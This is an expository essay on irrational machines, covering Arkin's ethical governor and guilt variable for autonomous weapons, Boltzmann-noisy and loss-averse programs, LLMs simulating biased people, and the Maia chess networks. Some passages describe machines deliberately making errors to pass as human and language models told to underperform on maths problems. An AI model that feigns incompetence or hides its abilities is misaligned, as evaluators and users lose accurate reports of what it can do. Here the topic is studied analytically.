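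Because scenario fulfilment is an error of inference, a program can make it too. Suppose an air-defence program starts with odds of 9 to 1 that an aircraft is hostile. It then receives three independent clues: the aircraft is climbing, it is in a commercial flight lane, and its radio signals match an airliner's. If each clue is four times as likely to come from an airliner as from an attacker, the program should divide the odds by four for each clue, which gives 9 to 64, or about a 12 per cent chance that the aircraft is hostile. But if an engineer worried about faulty sensors had told the program to discard any reading that conflicted with its current classification, it would discard all three clues and still put the chance at 90 per cent. Like the heat-seeking missile that disregarded its own camera, this program would be irrational in the behavioural sense. Arkin is right that a robot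 need not have this fault, but leaving out emotions is not enough to prevent it.

A machine can also be misled when all the evidence agrees. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Ramos's snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to shoot, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

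Ramos had been fighting for most of a day and could hear the unease in his squad leaders' voices, but his decision followed from the reports he had. Suppose each of the three reports was four times as likely if the enemy was there as if it was not. Starting from even odds that the enemy was there, a program that treated the reports as independent would reach 64 to 1, or more than 98 per cent. But if the snipers and gunners saw movement partly because the intercepts had led them to expect it, the three reports together might be worth little more than one, giving odds of about 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Even a machine that never tired would have overestimated the odds unless someone had specified how the reports were connected or it had learned this from earlier cases.

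Ramos thinks that artificial intelligence might have helped that day by flagging contradictions between the sensor feeds, but he still wants a person to decide whether to kill. He writes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that a child crouching beside a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Interpreting such a scene takes judgement, and in his view "AI computes; it does not judge." That may be true, but we cannot infer from it whether a machine or a tired platoon leader would shoot more bystanders. Ramos and Arkin also disagree less than they first appear to, since Arkin too limits his hopes to narrow settings.

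### A governor for weapons and a number called guilt

Arkin did not think it was enough to leave emotions out. He and two colleagues designed software to stop a robot from using force unlawfully, described by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. Once the robot has authority to use lethal force, the governor makes a series of checks:

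1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty?
2. Would the attack break any prohibition taken from the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement? A single breach blocks it.
3. Do the rules of engagement positively require an attack? If they do not, the robot holds its fire.
4. Is there a combination of weapon, aim and release point that would probably destroy the target without excessive harm to civilians? If there is none, the robot does not attack.

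Arkin and colleagues tested a prototype governor in a simulation loosely based on a real event. A drone with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers inside a marked zone found a group of them at a funeral. The drone's control software proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because one of its rules prohibited attacks near cultural landmarks, and the cemetery counted as one. The governor then reported the reason to the human commander. The governor had no concept of mourning, so the same funeral on an open road would have needed a different rule to protect it.

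The governor also works only if something else has identified the target correctly. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that such identification was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. Sharkey thought this left the hardest part undone, since the governor had no sensors and could not distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". Recognition software has improved greatly since 2012, but the objection still applies wherever the software fails, because the governor can apply its rules only to the labels it receives.

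A second component, the ethical adaptor, deals with what happens after a mistake. It contains a single number, which its designers called guilt. After each attack, the robot compares the damage with what it had forecast. If the damage was worse than forecast by more than a set margin, the number goes up. Criticism from operators also raises it. The increase is

*guilt* = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

where *β* measures how bad the outcome was, *θ* is a threshold set for each robot, and *a* is a scaling factor that gets smaller as the mission becomes more important. To calculate *β*, the adaptor multiplies each kind of harm by a weight and adds up the results, together with any input from the operator. In the demonstration, a noncombatant death had a weight of 1. Underestimating deaths beyond what the mission allowed had a weight of 50 for each level of misjudgement, and underestimating damage to buildings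 a weight of 25. A friendly casualty had an infinite weight, so one was enough to push guilt to its maximum.

In the simulated mission, an unmanned helicopter dropped a guided bomb after forecasting no harm to civilians. The bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. With *a* at 0.75 for a mission of medium importance, and with the threshold and operator input left out, the calculation was 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75. This exceeded the limit for the helicopter's most destructive weapons, so the adaptor disabled its bombs and left it with missiles and a gun. Its next attack, with a missile, also killed more noncombatants than forecast. Guilt reached the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disabled all the weapons. The helicopter could still fly reconnaissance, but it could not fire again unless an operator overrode the adaptor or people reviewed the mission after its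 return.

Guilt can only rise during a mission, so a mistake can make the robot less dangerous but never more. The soldiers in the Iraq survey who had lost comrades tended to change in the opposite direction. But how much guilt the robot accumulates depends on people's values. On a mission of high importance, *a* falls to 0.5, and the same two deaths and damaged building add only 38.5. The robot's own assessment adds guilt only when it underestimated the harm, so deaths it forecast correctly add nothing this way. Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily to show that the mechanism worked, but people would have to choose them for any working version.

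Sharkey compares the guilt variable to a thermostat, which cuts off the heat when the temperature reaches a set value. He would rather call it a "weapons disabler", because the word "guilt" suggests an awareness of responsibility that the program does not have. Arkin and colleagues agree that the robot feels nothing. But their guilt variable makes the robot more restrained after it has done harm, which is part of what guilt does in people. If engineers can reproduce a useful effect of an emotion without the feeling, they can presumably also reproduce a harmful effect, whether they mean to or not.

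### Real soldiers and ideal ones

Critics of autonomous weapons often say that robots lack the human qualities that protect civilians. When Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a ban, it warned that the weapons would lack compassion and other qualities that provide legal and non-legal checks on killing. It described a soldier who meets a frightened mother and her children, who are playing with toy guns. The soldier could identify with the mother's fear and see that the children were playing, but a robot might see only armed people.

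Heller answers that this example assumes an ideal soldier. He asks readers to imagine instead a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and has recently seen a close friend killed. The fighting is loud and close, and the boys are fifteen. The recruit may well mistake the mother's fear for anger, since people often misread faces. The recruit may also see a threat where there is none. In one experiment, American military cadets were more likely to mistake tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Heller concludes that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks clearly and controls every emotion.

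This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that soldiers usually read such scenes correctly. But Heller's comparison has a similar weakness, because it compares today's soldiers with possible future machines. He says it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obey the laws of war better than people. Sharkey points out that soldiers' failings do not show that robots would do better. To show that, someone would have to test real soldiers and a real machine on the same scenes, including some with children and toy guns.

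Sharkey would spend the money on better ethical training and closer monitoring of soldiers instead. After the 2006 survey, the US Army revised courses to give more attention to battlefield ethics, according to its *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. Heller doubts that training can do much about errors of judgement in combat. Techniques such as considering the opposite of a decision before making it take time, and a US Army review concluded that soldiers in combat might not have it. This objection applies mainly to training people out of bias, and less to the failures of leadership that the survey also found, such as officers who had not made it clear that mistreatment was forbidden.

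### What restrains soldiers

Compassion is hard to measure because investigators can count the victims of a massacre, but rarely the people whom a soldier had in his sights and let go. Arkin himself cites interviews with about 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, in which only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the opportunity. Historians have disputed the 15 per cent figure, but if it is even roughly right, many men were reluctant to kill. Heller puts the share of soldiers who fired in Vietnam at about 90 per cent, and attributes soldiers' willingness to kill to training and the instinct for self-preservation. This suggests that an army can largely overcome the reluctance if it wants to.

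Heller also argues that compassion matters less than critics suppose. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the people below, and compassion cannot stop a soldier from killing a civilian he has mistaken for a combatant. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another of 50 per cent for Afghanistan alone. On these figures, a machine that identified people more accurately could save many lives without any compassion, though it would not save people who were killed knowingly.

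Fear of punishment can also restrain soldiers. A robot cannot fear a court martial, so the law can deter only the people who design, program and deploy it. Human Rights Watch warned that this deterrent would weaken if nobody could be held accountable for what the robot did. Heller thinks critics exaggerate this problem, because people who deliberately use a robot to commit a war crime would be as guilty as if they had used a rifle.

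### Atrocities that someone orders

Arkin's case is weakest for atrocities committed as policy. He reproduces a list of twelve reasons why people kill civilians in war. It includes revenge, listed as an emotional reason, but also forcing a population to obey, gaining a strategic advantage, looting, and killing people who might become fighters later. A calm commander can act for any of the last four reasons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter has raised a similar objection about wartime rape, which commanders have sometimes ordered, although supporters of robots treat it as a crime of passion or indiscipline.

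Arkin replies that such reasons are alien to artificial intelligence and that nobody should build them into a weapon. But the robot does not need to share its commander's reasons. A government that wants to empty a district by terror needs only a machine that attacks whoever is there. If it sent soldiers instead, a few might refuse. Human Rights Watch warned in a statement carried by Common Dreams (2012) that autocrats could abuse fully autonomous weapons, which could show no compassion for their victims.

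Heller answers that a robot could have the equivalent of a conscience that no one can overrule. If programmers made it impossible for a weapon to attack anything it had classified as civilian, it would refuse every illegal order to do so, whereas soldiers often obey such orders. Arkin proposed a similar design that stores the laws of war in a part of the memory that nobody could change without special permission from two people. That might stop an officer who acts alone, but not a government that controls both permissions or buys robots without this restriction. Similarly, an operator who accepts responsibility can override the guilt variable and re-enable the weapons.

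Pressure from superiors can also lead to war crimes without a criminal order. Arkin lists demands for a high body count among the causes of war crimes. Training a system to maximise the number of enemies killed would create the same pressure, and the system could raise its count by classifying more people as enemies.

### Avoidance without fear

A machine could also acquire the harmful effects of an emotion through experience. In *The Irrational Machine* (2025), the British computer scientist Daniel Howard argues that robots which learn from bad experiences will develop habits that look like phobias. He calls a machine neurotic when its behaviour follows its own internal logic but looks counterproductive to an observer who knows the real situation.

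He built a simulated agent that searches for food on a ten-by-ten grid of squares. Rocks block some routes. The agent can see where all the food is, but not which of it is poisonous. When it eats something poisonous, or finds little or no food, it stores a bad memory that adds a penalty for passing through the squares involved. A standard route-planning program then picks the route that seems to have the lowest total of moves and penalties.

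Howard shows two detours. In one, the agent took a 12-move route to food 10 moves away. The route's calculated cost was 20.2, of which 8.2 came from bad memories. In the other, the agent went to food five moves away instead of food four moves away. Nothing blocked the shorter routes. New food appeared at random places, so a square where the agent had once found poison was not especially likely to hold poison again.

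These effects are small and come from two selected examples. Howard does not report how often detours occurred or how much food the agent lost because of them. He also describes more than a dozen other "neuroses", such as switching back and forth between two equally good routes, but mostly illustrates them with diagrams. He built the aversion to bad experiences into the agent, which learned only which places to avoid. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can keep avoiding a harmless place because of what happened there before, without feeling anything, but not that learning machines usually end up this way.

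Whether the detours were irrational depends on what the agent could have known. An agent with no information about where food would appear next might reasonably avoid a place where it had been poisoned. Avoiding it is harder to defend if the agent has since crossed similar squares many times without harm but still gives the old memory the same weight.

A similar mechanism in a weapon could do more harm than wasting a few moves. In Heller's example, a soldier who survives an ambush by a man hiding a rifle under civilian robes becomes more likely to see anyone dressed that way as a threat. If a patrol robot raised its threat scores after every attack, and gave an ambush far more weight than the thousands of harmless people it had passed, one such ambush might lead it to treat every man in robes as dangerous. If every robot in the army shared its software, they might all do the same. Engineers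 could make the ambush's weight fade over time, but they would have to decide how quickly, because if it faded too soon the robot might walk into the next ambush.

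## Writing errors and biases into a program

Howard's agent avoided harmless squares because he had written a penalty for bad memories into it. Programmers can build in mistakes just as easily. Turing thought a machine could hide its accuracy by deliberately getting sums wrong, and his 1950 article includes what looks like an example. In a sample conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105621 instead of the correct 105721.

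IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error* argues that such a good mathematician is unlikely to have left the slip in by accident, and interprets it as a trick to fool the interrogator. The wrong answer fits that interpretation, because anyone who adds the numbers by hand and forgets to carry the 1 from the tens to the hundreds gets 105621. The pause fits too, since Turing thought that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. But Turing never said that the slip was deliberate, and a forgotten carry is also what one would expect from someone who made up the example in a hurry.

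A program needs only one extra instruction to make mistakes like this, such as "in one sum out of twenty, drop a carry". The machine then reaches a wrong conclusion while functioning correctly. Turing added that a mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable kind of mistake. If the machine had answered "7", the interrogator would have suspected a broken machine rather than a careless person.

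Later programmers used the same trick. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a version of Turing's test in 2014, posed as a 13-year-old boy who spoke English as a second language, so that judges would blame its poor grammar on his age and background. IEEE Spectrum also notes that programmers wrote the "umms" into Google's voice assistant Duplex by hand.

### Choosing badly at random

Dropping carries only works for sums. A more general method works for any decision in which the programmer can give each option a utility, a number for how good it is. The program then picks option *i* with probability

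*P*(*i*) = exp(*βU*ᵢ) / [exp(*βU*₁) + exp(*βU*₂) + exp(*βU*₃) + …]

where *U*ᵢ is the option's utility and exp(*x*) is the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. The parameter *β*, which is unrelated to the *β* in Arkin's guilt formula, controls how reliably the program picks good options. Researchers call this rule Boltzmann rationality. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, choice is completely random when *β* is zero, and approaches a fixed choice of the best option as *β* grows towards infinity.

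Suppose a simulated drone can follow an enemy truck (utility 1), fly home (0) or attack a bus (−4). With *β* at 1, the three exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 0.018, which add up to 3.737. Dividing each by the total gives the probabilities in the middle column:

| | *β* = 0 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the truck | 33.3% | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Fly home | 33.3% | 26.8% | 11.9% |
| Attack the bus | 33.3% | 0.5% | 0.004% |

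At *β* = 1 the drone attacks the bus about 49 times in 10,000 decisions, and at *β* = 2 about 4 times in 100,000. Doubling *β* cuts needless flights home by a little more than half but attacks on the bus more than a hundredfold, because the formula makes serious errors much rarer than minor ones.

However, no finite *β* makes a disaster impossible. At *β* = 2, a fleet making a million such decisions a day would still attack about 40 buses a day. A programmer who wants only harmless blunders has to remove the bus from the list of options before the program chooses. The effect of *β* also depends on the scale of the utilities, since doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling *β*.

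Economists often put the randomness in how options are valued instead of in the choice itself. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes a random-utility model in which an option's utility is *V* + *ε*, a systematic part plus a random error, and the consumer takes the option with the highest total. A drone programmed this way would slightly misjudge the value of each option, then always choose the one it rated highest. If the errors follow one particular distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those given by the formula above.

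### Writing in a dislike of losses

People also make errors that lean in one direction. According to prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people choose under risk, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and losses weigh more. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured this in 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. They described the students' choices with a value function:

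*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain, and *v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for a loss

The exponent 0.88 means a second $100 adds slightly less value than the first. The factor 2.25 means a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain. Both numbers are medians, and individual students differed. The full theory also replaces probabilities with weights that exaggerate small chances, but the following example leaves out this step.

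Suppose a program that uses this function can take an even chance of winning 100 or losing 60. On average the gamble is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = +20. But the function values the gain at 100^0.88, or about 57.5, and the loss at −2.25 × 60^0.88, or about −82.6. The average of these two values is about −12.5, which is lower than the zero for doing nothing, so the program rejects the gamble.

It would accept only if the possible loss were below about 40. The students were a little more willing to gamble than this simplified function implies. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted a chance of winning $202, whereas the function requires about $251.

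Refusing the gamble once is easy to defend, because someone who needs the 60 for rent might sensibly do the same, but refusing it every time is harder to justify. A program that evaluates each gamble separately would refuse all of a hundred such gambles, even though together they would bring in 2,000 on average and have less than a 1% chance of an overall loss.

The program's choice also depends on the starting point from which it measures gains and losses. Suppose it has 60 in cash. If it measures from 60, the gamble offers a gain of 100 or a loss of 60, and the program refuses it. If the programmer sets the starting point at zero, the program chooses between a sure 60 and an even chance of 160 or nothing. The possible final amounts are the same, but the gamble now has a value of about 43.5 and the sure 60 only 36.7, so the program accepts the gamble.

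The students' choices shifted in a similar way. In a 50-50 gamble that could lose money, they wanted about $62 more on the better outcome to make up for a $30 drop in the worse one. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to every outcome, so that nobody could lose, the students wanted only $29 more for the same drop.

### What an opponent can learn

An opponent who watches the noisy drone can learn how often it attacks buses, but not which decision will be the next bad one. The loss-averse program is easier to exploit because it refuses this gamble every time, and an opponent who learns this can make money from it. If the program were already committed to the gamble, it would pay up to about 7 to get out. The opponent could take over the gamble, collect the 7 and gain 27 on average from each trade. An opponent who waits long enough can also benefit from noise, but cannot choose when an error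 happens or in which direction.

Random errors also tend to cancel out. If 101 noisy drones with *β* at 1 each voted independently and the majority decided, they would almost always follow the truck. But 101 copies of the loss-averse program would vote unanimously to refuse the gamble.

The randomness can be simulated. Turing pointed out that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine contains a random element, because a program can get a similar effect from the digits of π. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that returned a sixteen-figure number for any sixteen-figure number it was given, and he defied anyone to predict its outputs for new numbers from its earlier outputs. A designer who knows where the digits come from can replay every "random" error exactly, which helps with testing, but an enemy who stole the program could do the same.

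The difference between noise and bias has caused trouble for researchers who try to infer what people want from what they do. Many assume that people choose according to the Boltzmann formula. The assumption is attractive because researchers can infer how strongly a noisy chooser prefers one option to another, rather than only which one it prefers, as with a flawless chooser. The drone, for example, is about 2.7 times as likely to follow the truck as to fly home, so if *β* is known to be 1, the utilities must differ by 1.

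But the method can fail badly when the errors are systematic. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) reports that in some environments the method predicted people's behaviour no better than a random baseline. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating a short-sighted agent's choices as noise led to very poor inferences about its goals. Knowing the right type of bias improved these inferences a great deal, even when the assumed strength of the bias was wrong.

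Adjusting *β* is only a partial remedy. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that estimating *β* from the choices helped somewhat, but that no value could fully describe some biased agents. Another approach is to learn the bias from examples. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this on simulated agents, including some that gave too much weight to near-term rewards. Learning the bias generally worked better than assuming noise, but in some noise-free cases it worked worse than assuming a perfect chooser.

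Developers who fine-tune language models on human ratings often treat the raters' departures from their real preferences as uniform noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) attributes this to the usual method's fixed rationality parameter, *β*, and proposes changing *β* so that less reliable comparisons count for less.

### Whether an intended error is irrational

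It may seem odd to call a program irrational if it makes exactly the mistakes its designer wanted. The judgment depends on whether we measure the program against its designer's aim, the objective stated in its code, or an observer's own standard.

Turing's machine gets the sum wrong by the interrogator's standard, but it isn't irrational, because its objective is to pass for a person and the wrong answer serves that objective. Whether the loss-averse program is irrational depends on the objective used to judge it. If its objective is to maximise *v*, it does so perfectly, and it should also satisfy a designer who wanted a realistic imitation of people. An observer who thinks it should make money will call its refusals irrational. The noisy drone does badly even by its own utilities, because its code ranks the options and then sometimes picks the worst.

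A defender of the drone could answer that its real objective is to choose with precisely those probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how easy such answers are to construct. They describe an agent as a reward function, which says what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. Any fixed pattern of behaviour fits at least three descriptions:

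- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else, and its planner always picks the highest reward.
- All the rewards are reversed, and its planner always picks the lowest.
- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards are.

Under these descriptions, the loss-averse program loves refusing the gamble, hates refusing but always does what it hates, or has no goal and refuses out of fixed habit. Watching it for longer cannot show which is correct, because all three predict the same behaviour in every situation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these odd descriptions are among the simplest available, and simpler than a reasonable account of a person with real wants and human biases.

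They conclude that an observer has to start with some assumptions about what an agent wants or how it reasons, because behaviour alone cannot supply them. They note that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that people share many such assumptions.

This is a serious problem for anyone who has only a record of behaviour, such as an enemy watching a drone from the ground. It is less serious for an owner, who may have the specification, the code and the contract, which can show, for instance, that people acquired the program to make money. If so, the change in its choice when the starting point moved is hard to excuse, because no way of valuing the final sums could justify both refusing and accepting the gamble. One could still say that the program values the starting point for its own sake, but the owner would have no reason to care.

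On the behavioural definition, whether a machine is irrational depends on the aim people have assigned to it, and that aim can change while the code stays the same. If an air force uses the noisy drone as an opponent in a flight simulator, its blunders serve the aim because they give trainees something to exploit. If the same software runs a real drone with orders to spare civilians, the same choices become irrational, even though the designer intended every probability. An apparent error can also serve an aim outside a simulation, as when a government feigns madness to frighten a rival.

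### Why people build agents that choose badly

Trainees need opponents they can sometimes beat, which is also why programmers weaken chess engines. Strong players need imperfect opponents too. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe research in which a strategy that is optimal against rational opponents earned less than was possible against irrational ones. A machine that had practised only against flawless play might therefore fail to exploit a real enemy's mistakes. They also cite an experiment in which adding somewhat random artificial agents to groups of people improved the groups' performance.

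Random choice is sometimes the best strategy. If a guard always checks the north gate at midnight, a thief can learn when to try the south gate, so the guard should vary the route unpredictably. A program that randomized its choices for this reason would look noisy without making an error.

Researchers also build biased agents to test their methods. Nobody knows exactly what real people wanted or which bias affected them, but researchers write both into a simulated agent, so they can check whether the method recovers them.

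Programmed biases are also used in simulated crowds. An economist might want thousands of artificial households that save too little, and a military planner might want a simulated town whose residents don't all find the best way out during a bombardment. Experiments on people are expensive and raise ethical problems, and writing a formula for every bias is laborious. Since language models learn from what people write, some researchers have tried using them to generate the human behaviour instead.

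### Asking language models to choose badly

One of these attempts came mainly from researchers at the bank J.P. Morgan. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play various people making four well-known kinds of decision. They collected ten answers for each situation, then trained a small neural network to imitate GPT-4's choices.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and an agent trained in the ordinary way did. When GPT-4 played "a human called Jerry", the resulting agent refused offers below $2, so the proposer settled on offering $2. When Jerry cared a lot about fairness, the split became roughly even. The match that Coletta and colleagues see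 with studies of people is rough, because people in those studies often refused offers below $3.

Another test compared GPT-4 with an agent that used Tversky and Kahneman's formula, including its probability weights. GPT-4 was told to imagine that it had just won or lost a $5 bet and could bet another $5. After a loss, it accepted the second bet all ten times when the chance of winning was 40 per cent, although accepting lost $1 on average. After a win, it accepted only half the time, even with a 60 per cent chance of winning. Once the odds reached 80 to 20, it always made the choice that paid better on average. The formula-based agent behaved similarly, avoiding risk after a win and seeking it after a loss.

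GPT-4 also took one sweet immediately when it played the role of a two-year-old, but waited to get two sweets when it played a five-year-old. When it played students who had a report due and a series of films to watch, each better than the last, the students with lower grades put off writing the report for longer.

These results show that a language model can supply a bias without anyone writing a formula for it. They are weaker evidence that it can do so in new situations, because GPT-4 had probably processed many descriptions of these famous experiments. Coletta and colleagues do not count memorisation as a flaw, since they want human-like behaviour however the model produces it, but they admit it is unclear whether anyone can trust such answers in unfamiliar settings. They also lengthened the children's wait from the original 15 minutes to two hours, after finding that GPT-4 was more inclined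 to wait when the time was short.

Getting a model to be bad at something proved harder. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, told seven models to act as a middle-school student who was weak at mathematics and made realistic mistakes. They gave each model 100 word problems, three times over, and then asked it to revise its answers to fit the role better. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models, all of which date from 2024:

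| | No role | Weak student | Weak student, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 74.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 46.0 |

One line of code is enough to produce Turing's wrong sum, but a page of instructions did not make o1's final answers wrong any more often than usual. The model did hesitate and make slips, but it then corrected them and reached the right answer. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that training had taught such models to go back over their mistakes, and that they did so even when the mistake was part of the role.

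The fall in Claude's accuracy to 27 per cent shows that some models could fail on request, but not that anyone could control how often they failed. When the prompt included an example of a weak student's wrong answer, Claude's accuracy rose from 74 to 93 per cent. When the prompt also specified the student's race, its accuracy after revision was about 90 per cent instead of 27, for each of the three races tested. The experiment did not compare the models with real pupils, so 27 per cent may be too low or too high to represent a weak student convincingly.

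Studies from 2026 report more success with biases than these models had with incompetence. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), models needed very little prompting to reproduce status quo bias, people's tendency to stay with the option already in place. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) also examined how people's biases change when a conversation is more mentally demanding. Models told only to act like humans showed the biases but mostly missed these changes. They came closer when the prompt named the biases, so the researcher had to know in advance what the simulation was supposed to reveal.

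A simulated crowd also needs variety. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) cites several studies in which models could match people's average answers but not the spread around them, even when researchers assigned the models different characters. Reusens and colleagues add that models may not play a character consistently, especially one with unusual preferences, and may fall back on stereotypes. If a planner filled a simulated town with such characters, too many might run for the same bridge, and the planner would learn little about what a real crowd would do.

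Developers can also make a bias more permanent by fine-tuning a model to show it. *HumanLLM* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to imitate human patterns of thought, including irrational biases, obedience to authority and antagonism. Its developers released it for research but warn that it may produce harmful or manipulative content in other uses. They advise against using it for automated negotiation or political messaging, and recommend further safety training before anyone deploys it outside research.

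## Training a machine to make the mistakes people make

A programmer who writes an error into a machine has to know beforehand which error to write. Researchers don't need to know this if they train a system on records of what people did, including their mistakes. The most detailed work of this kind is on chess, and it began with *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020). They trained a program to predict which move a player of a given strength would make, rather than to find the best move.

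### Why a weakened engine does not play like a weak player

Chess programs, or engines, have been stronger than any person since about 2005, so chess websites weaken them to give people a chance. The usual method is to limit how many moves ahead the engine searches. An engine limited to three moves examines everything within them and nothing beyond. A beginner may overlook a bishop in the far corner that can take his queen on the next move, yet remember a seven-move trap from a book, so the engine and the beginner might lose equally often while making different mistakes.

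McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether programs could name the move a player had made in a given position, using chess games from Lichess, a free website that rates its players. The average rating was 1525, and a player with a lead of 200 points wins about three times in four. The researchers drew 10,000 games from each of nine 100-point rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, with both players in the same band. They left out very fast games and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left. They also left out each side's first five moves, which players often know by heart. This gave about 500,000 positions per band.

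Weakening Stockfish, the leading traditional chess engine, did not make it play like a weak person. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions with different search limits, which matched between 33 and 41 per cent of the players' moves. Every version, including the weakest, predicted strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version was the best predictor of even fairly weak players, although it played far better than they did.

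Leela, another engine, learned chess by playing against itself, and some commentators thought that engines of this type had a more human style. Researchers can weaken it by taking a copy from early in its training. The strongest of eight copies matched up to 46 per cent of human players' moves, more than any version of Stockfish, but each copy matched players of all strengths nearly equally well. One intermediate copy matched 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. An early copy of Leela plays badly because the numbers that determine its moves are still close to random, and beginners do not choose their moves at random.

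### Nine networks and twelve million games each

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learned from games between people. They trained nine networks, one for each band, on 12 million games each. A network receives the current position and the last six moves by each side, and assigns a probability to every possible move. Training raises the probability of the move that the person made, whether it was good or bad, much as pretraining raises the probability of the next word in a text. The network predicts the most probable move, without searching ahead.

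The table shows which band each program predicted best, and how many moves it matched there:

| Program | Band predicted best | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 1 move deep | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weakest copy shown | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest copy | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia trained on 1100 players | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia trained on 1500 players | 1700 | 52.2% |
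| Maia trained on 1900 players | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each Maia network was most accurate for players at or near the rating band it had trained on, and less accurate for players further above or below it. The worst combination, the 1900 network predicting 1100 players, still matched 46 per cent of moves, the same as the best engine's highest score in any band.

Leela's 46 per cent is a better baseline for the 52.9 per cent than random guessing, and it makes the gain from human games about seven percentage points. A random guess among 20 legal moves would be right only 5 per cent of the time, but many positions have one obvious good move, such as taking back a piece, which an engine trained without human games will also find.

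Adding search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, although searching ahead is a large part of what makes Leela strong. Maia's 1100 and 1900 networks chose the same move 65 per cent of the time, more often than any Maia network agreed with any engine. This suggests that strong and weak amateurs play more like each other than like engines of similar strength.

### Predicting a blunder

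All the programs were less accurate when the player's move was bad. Maia was still almost always better than Leela at predicting large errors, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg got better results by training separate networks to predict only whether the next move would be a blunder. They defined a blunder as a move that cuts the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, according to Stockfish.

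The training data contained 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. In the test, half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The best network was right 67.7 per cent of the time when given only the position, and 71.7 per cent when also given the players' ratings, the time left on their clocks and Stockfish's evaluation of the position.

This would be less useful during a game than it sounds, because most moves are not blunders. Suppose 50 moves in 1,000 are blunders, and the network is right about 72 per cent of the time on both blunders and other moves. It would flag 36 blunders but also 266 other moves, so only about one warning in eight would be right.

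Predicting the errors of a group was easier than predicting whether a particular player would blunder. For positions that had come up more than ten times, a larger network predicted whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered, and was right 76.9 per cent of the time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggest that grouping decisions reduces the noise.

### From nine networks to one

Because the nine networks learned separately, their predictions were not very consistent with one another. They might imply that players find the right move at a rating of 1300, miss it at 1400 and find it again at 1500, which is not how people improve. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Averaged over three levels of skill, it matched 53.3 per cent of players' moves, against 51.4 per cent for the best of the original networks.

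The larger improvement was in consistency. In about 27 per cent of positions, the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with about 1 per cent for the original Maia. Changing the player's rating altered up to 22 per cent of the predicted moves, while changing the opponent's rating altered no more than 6 per cent.

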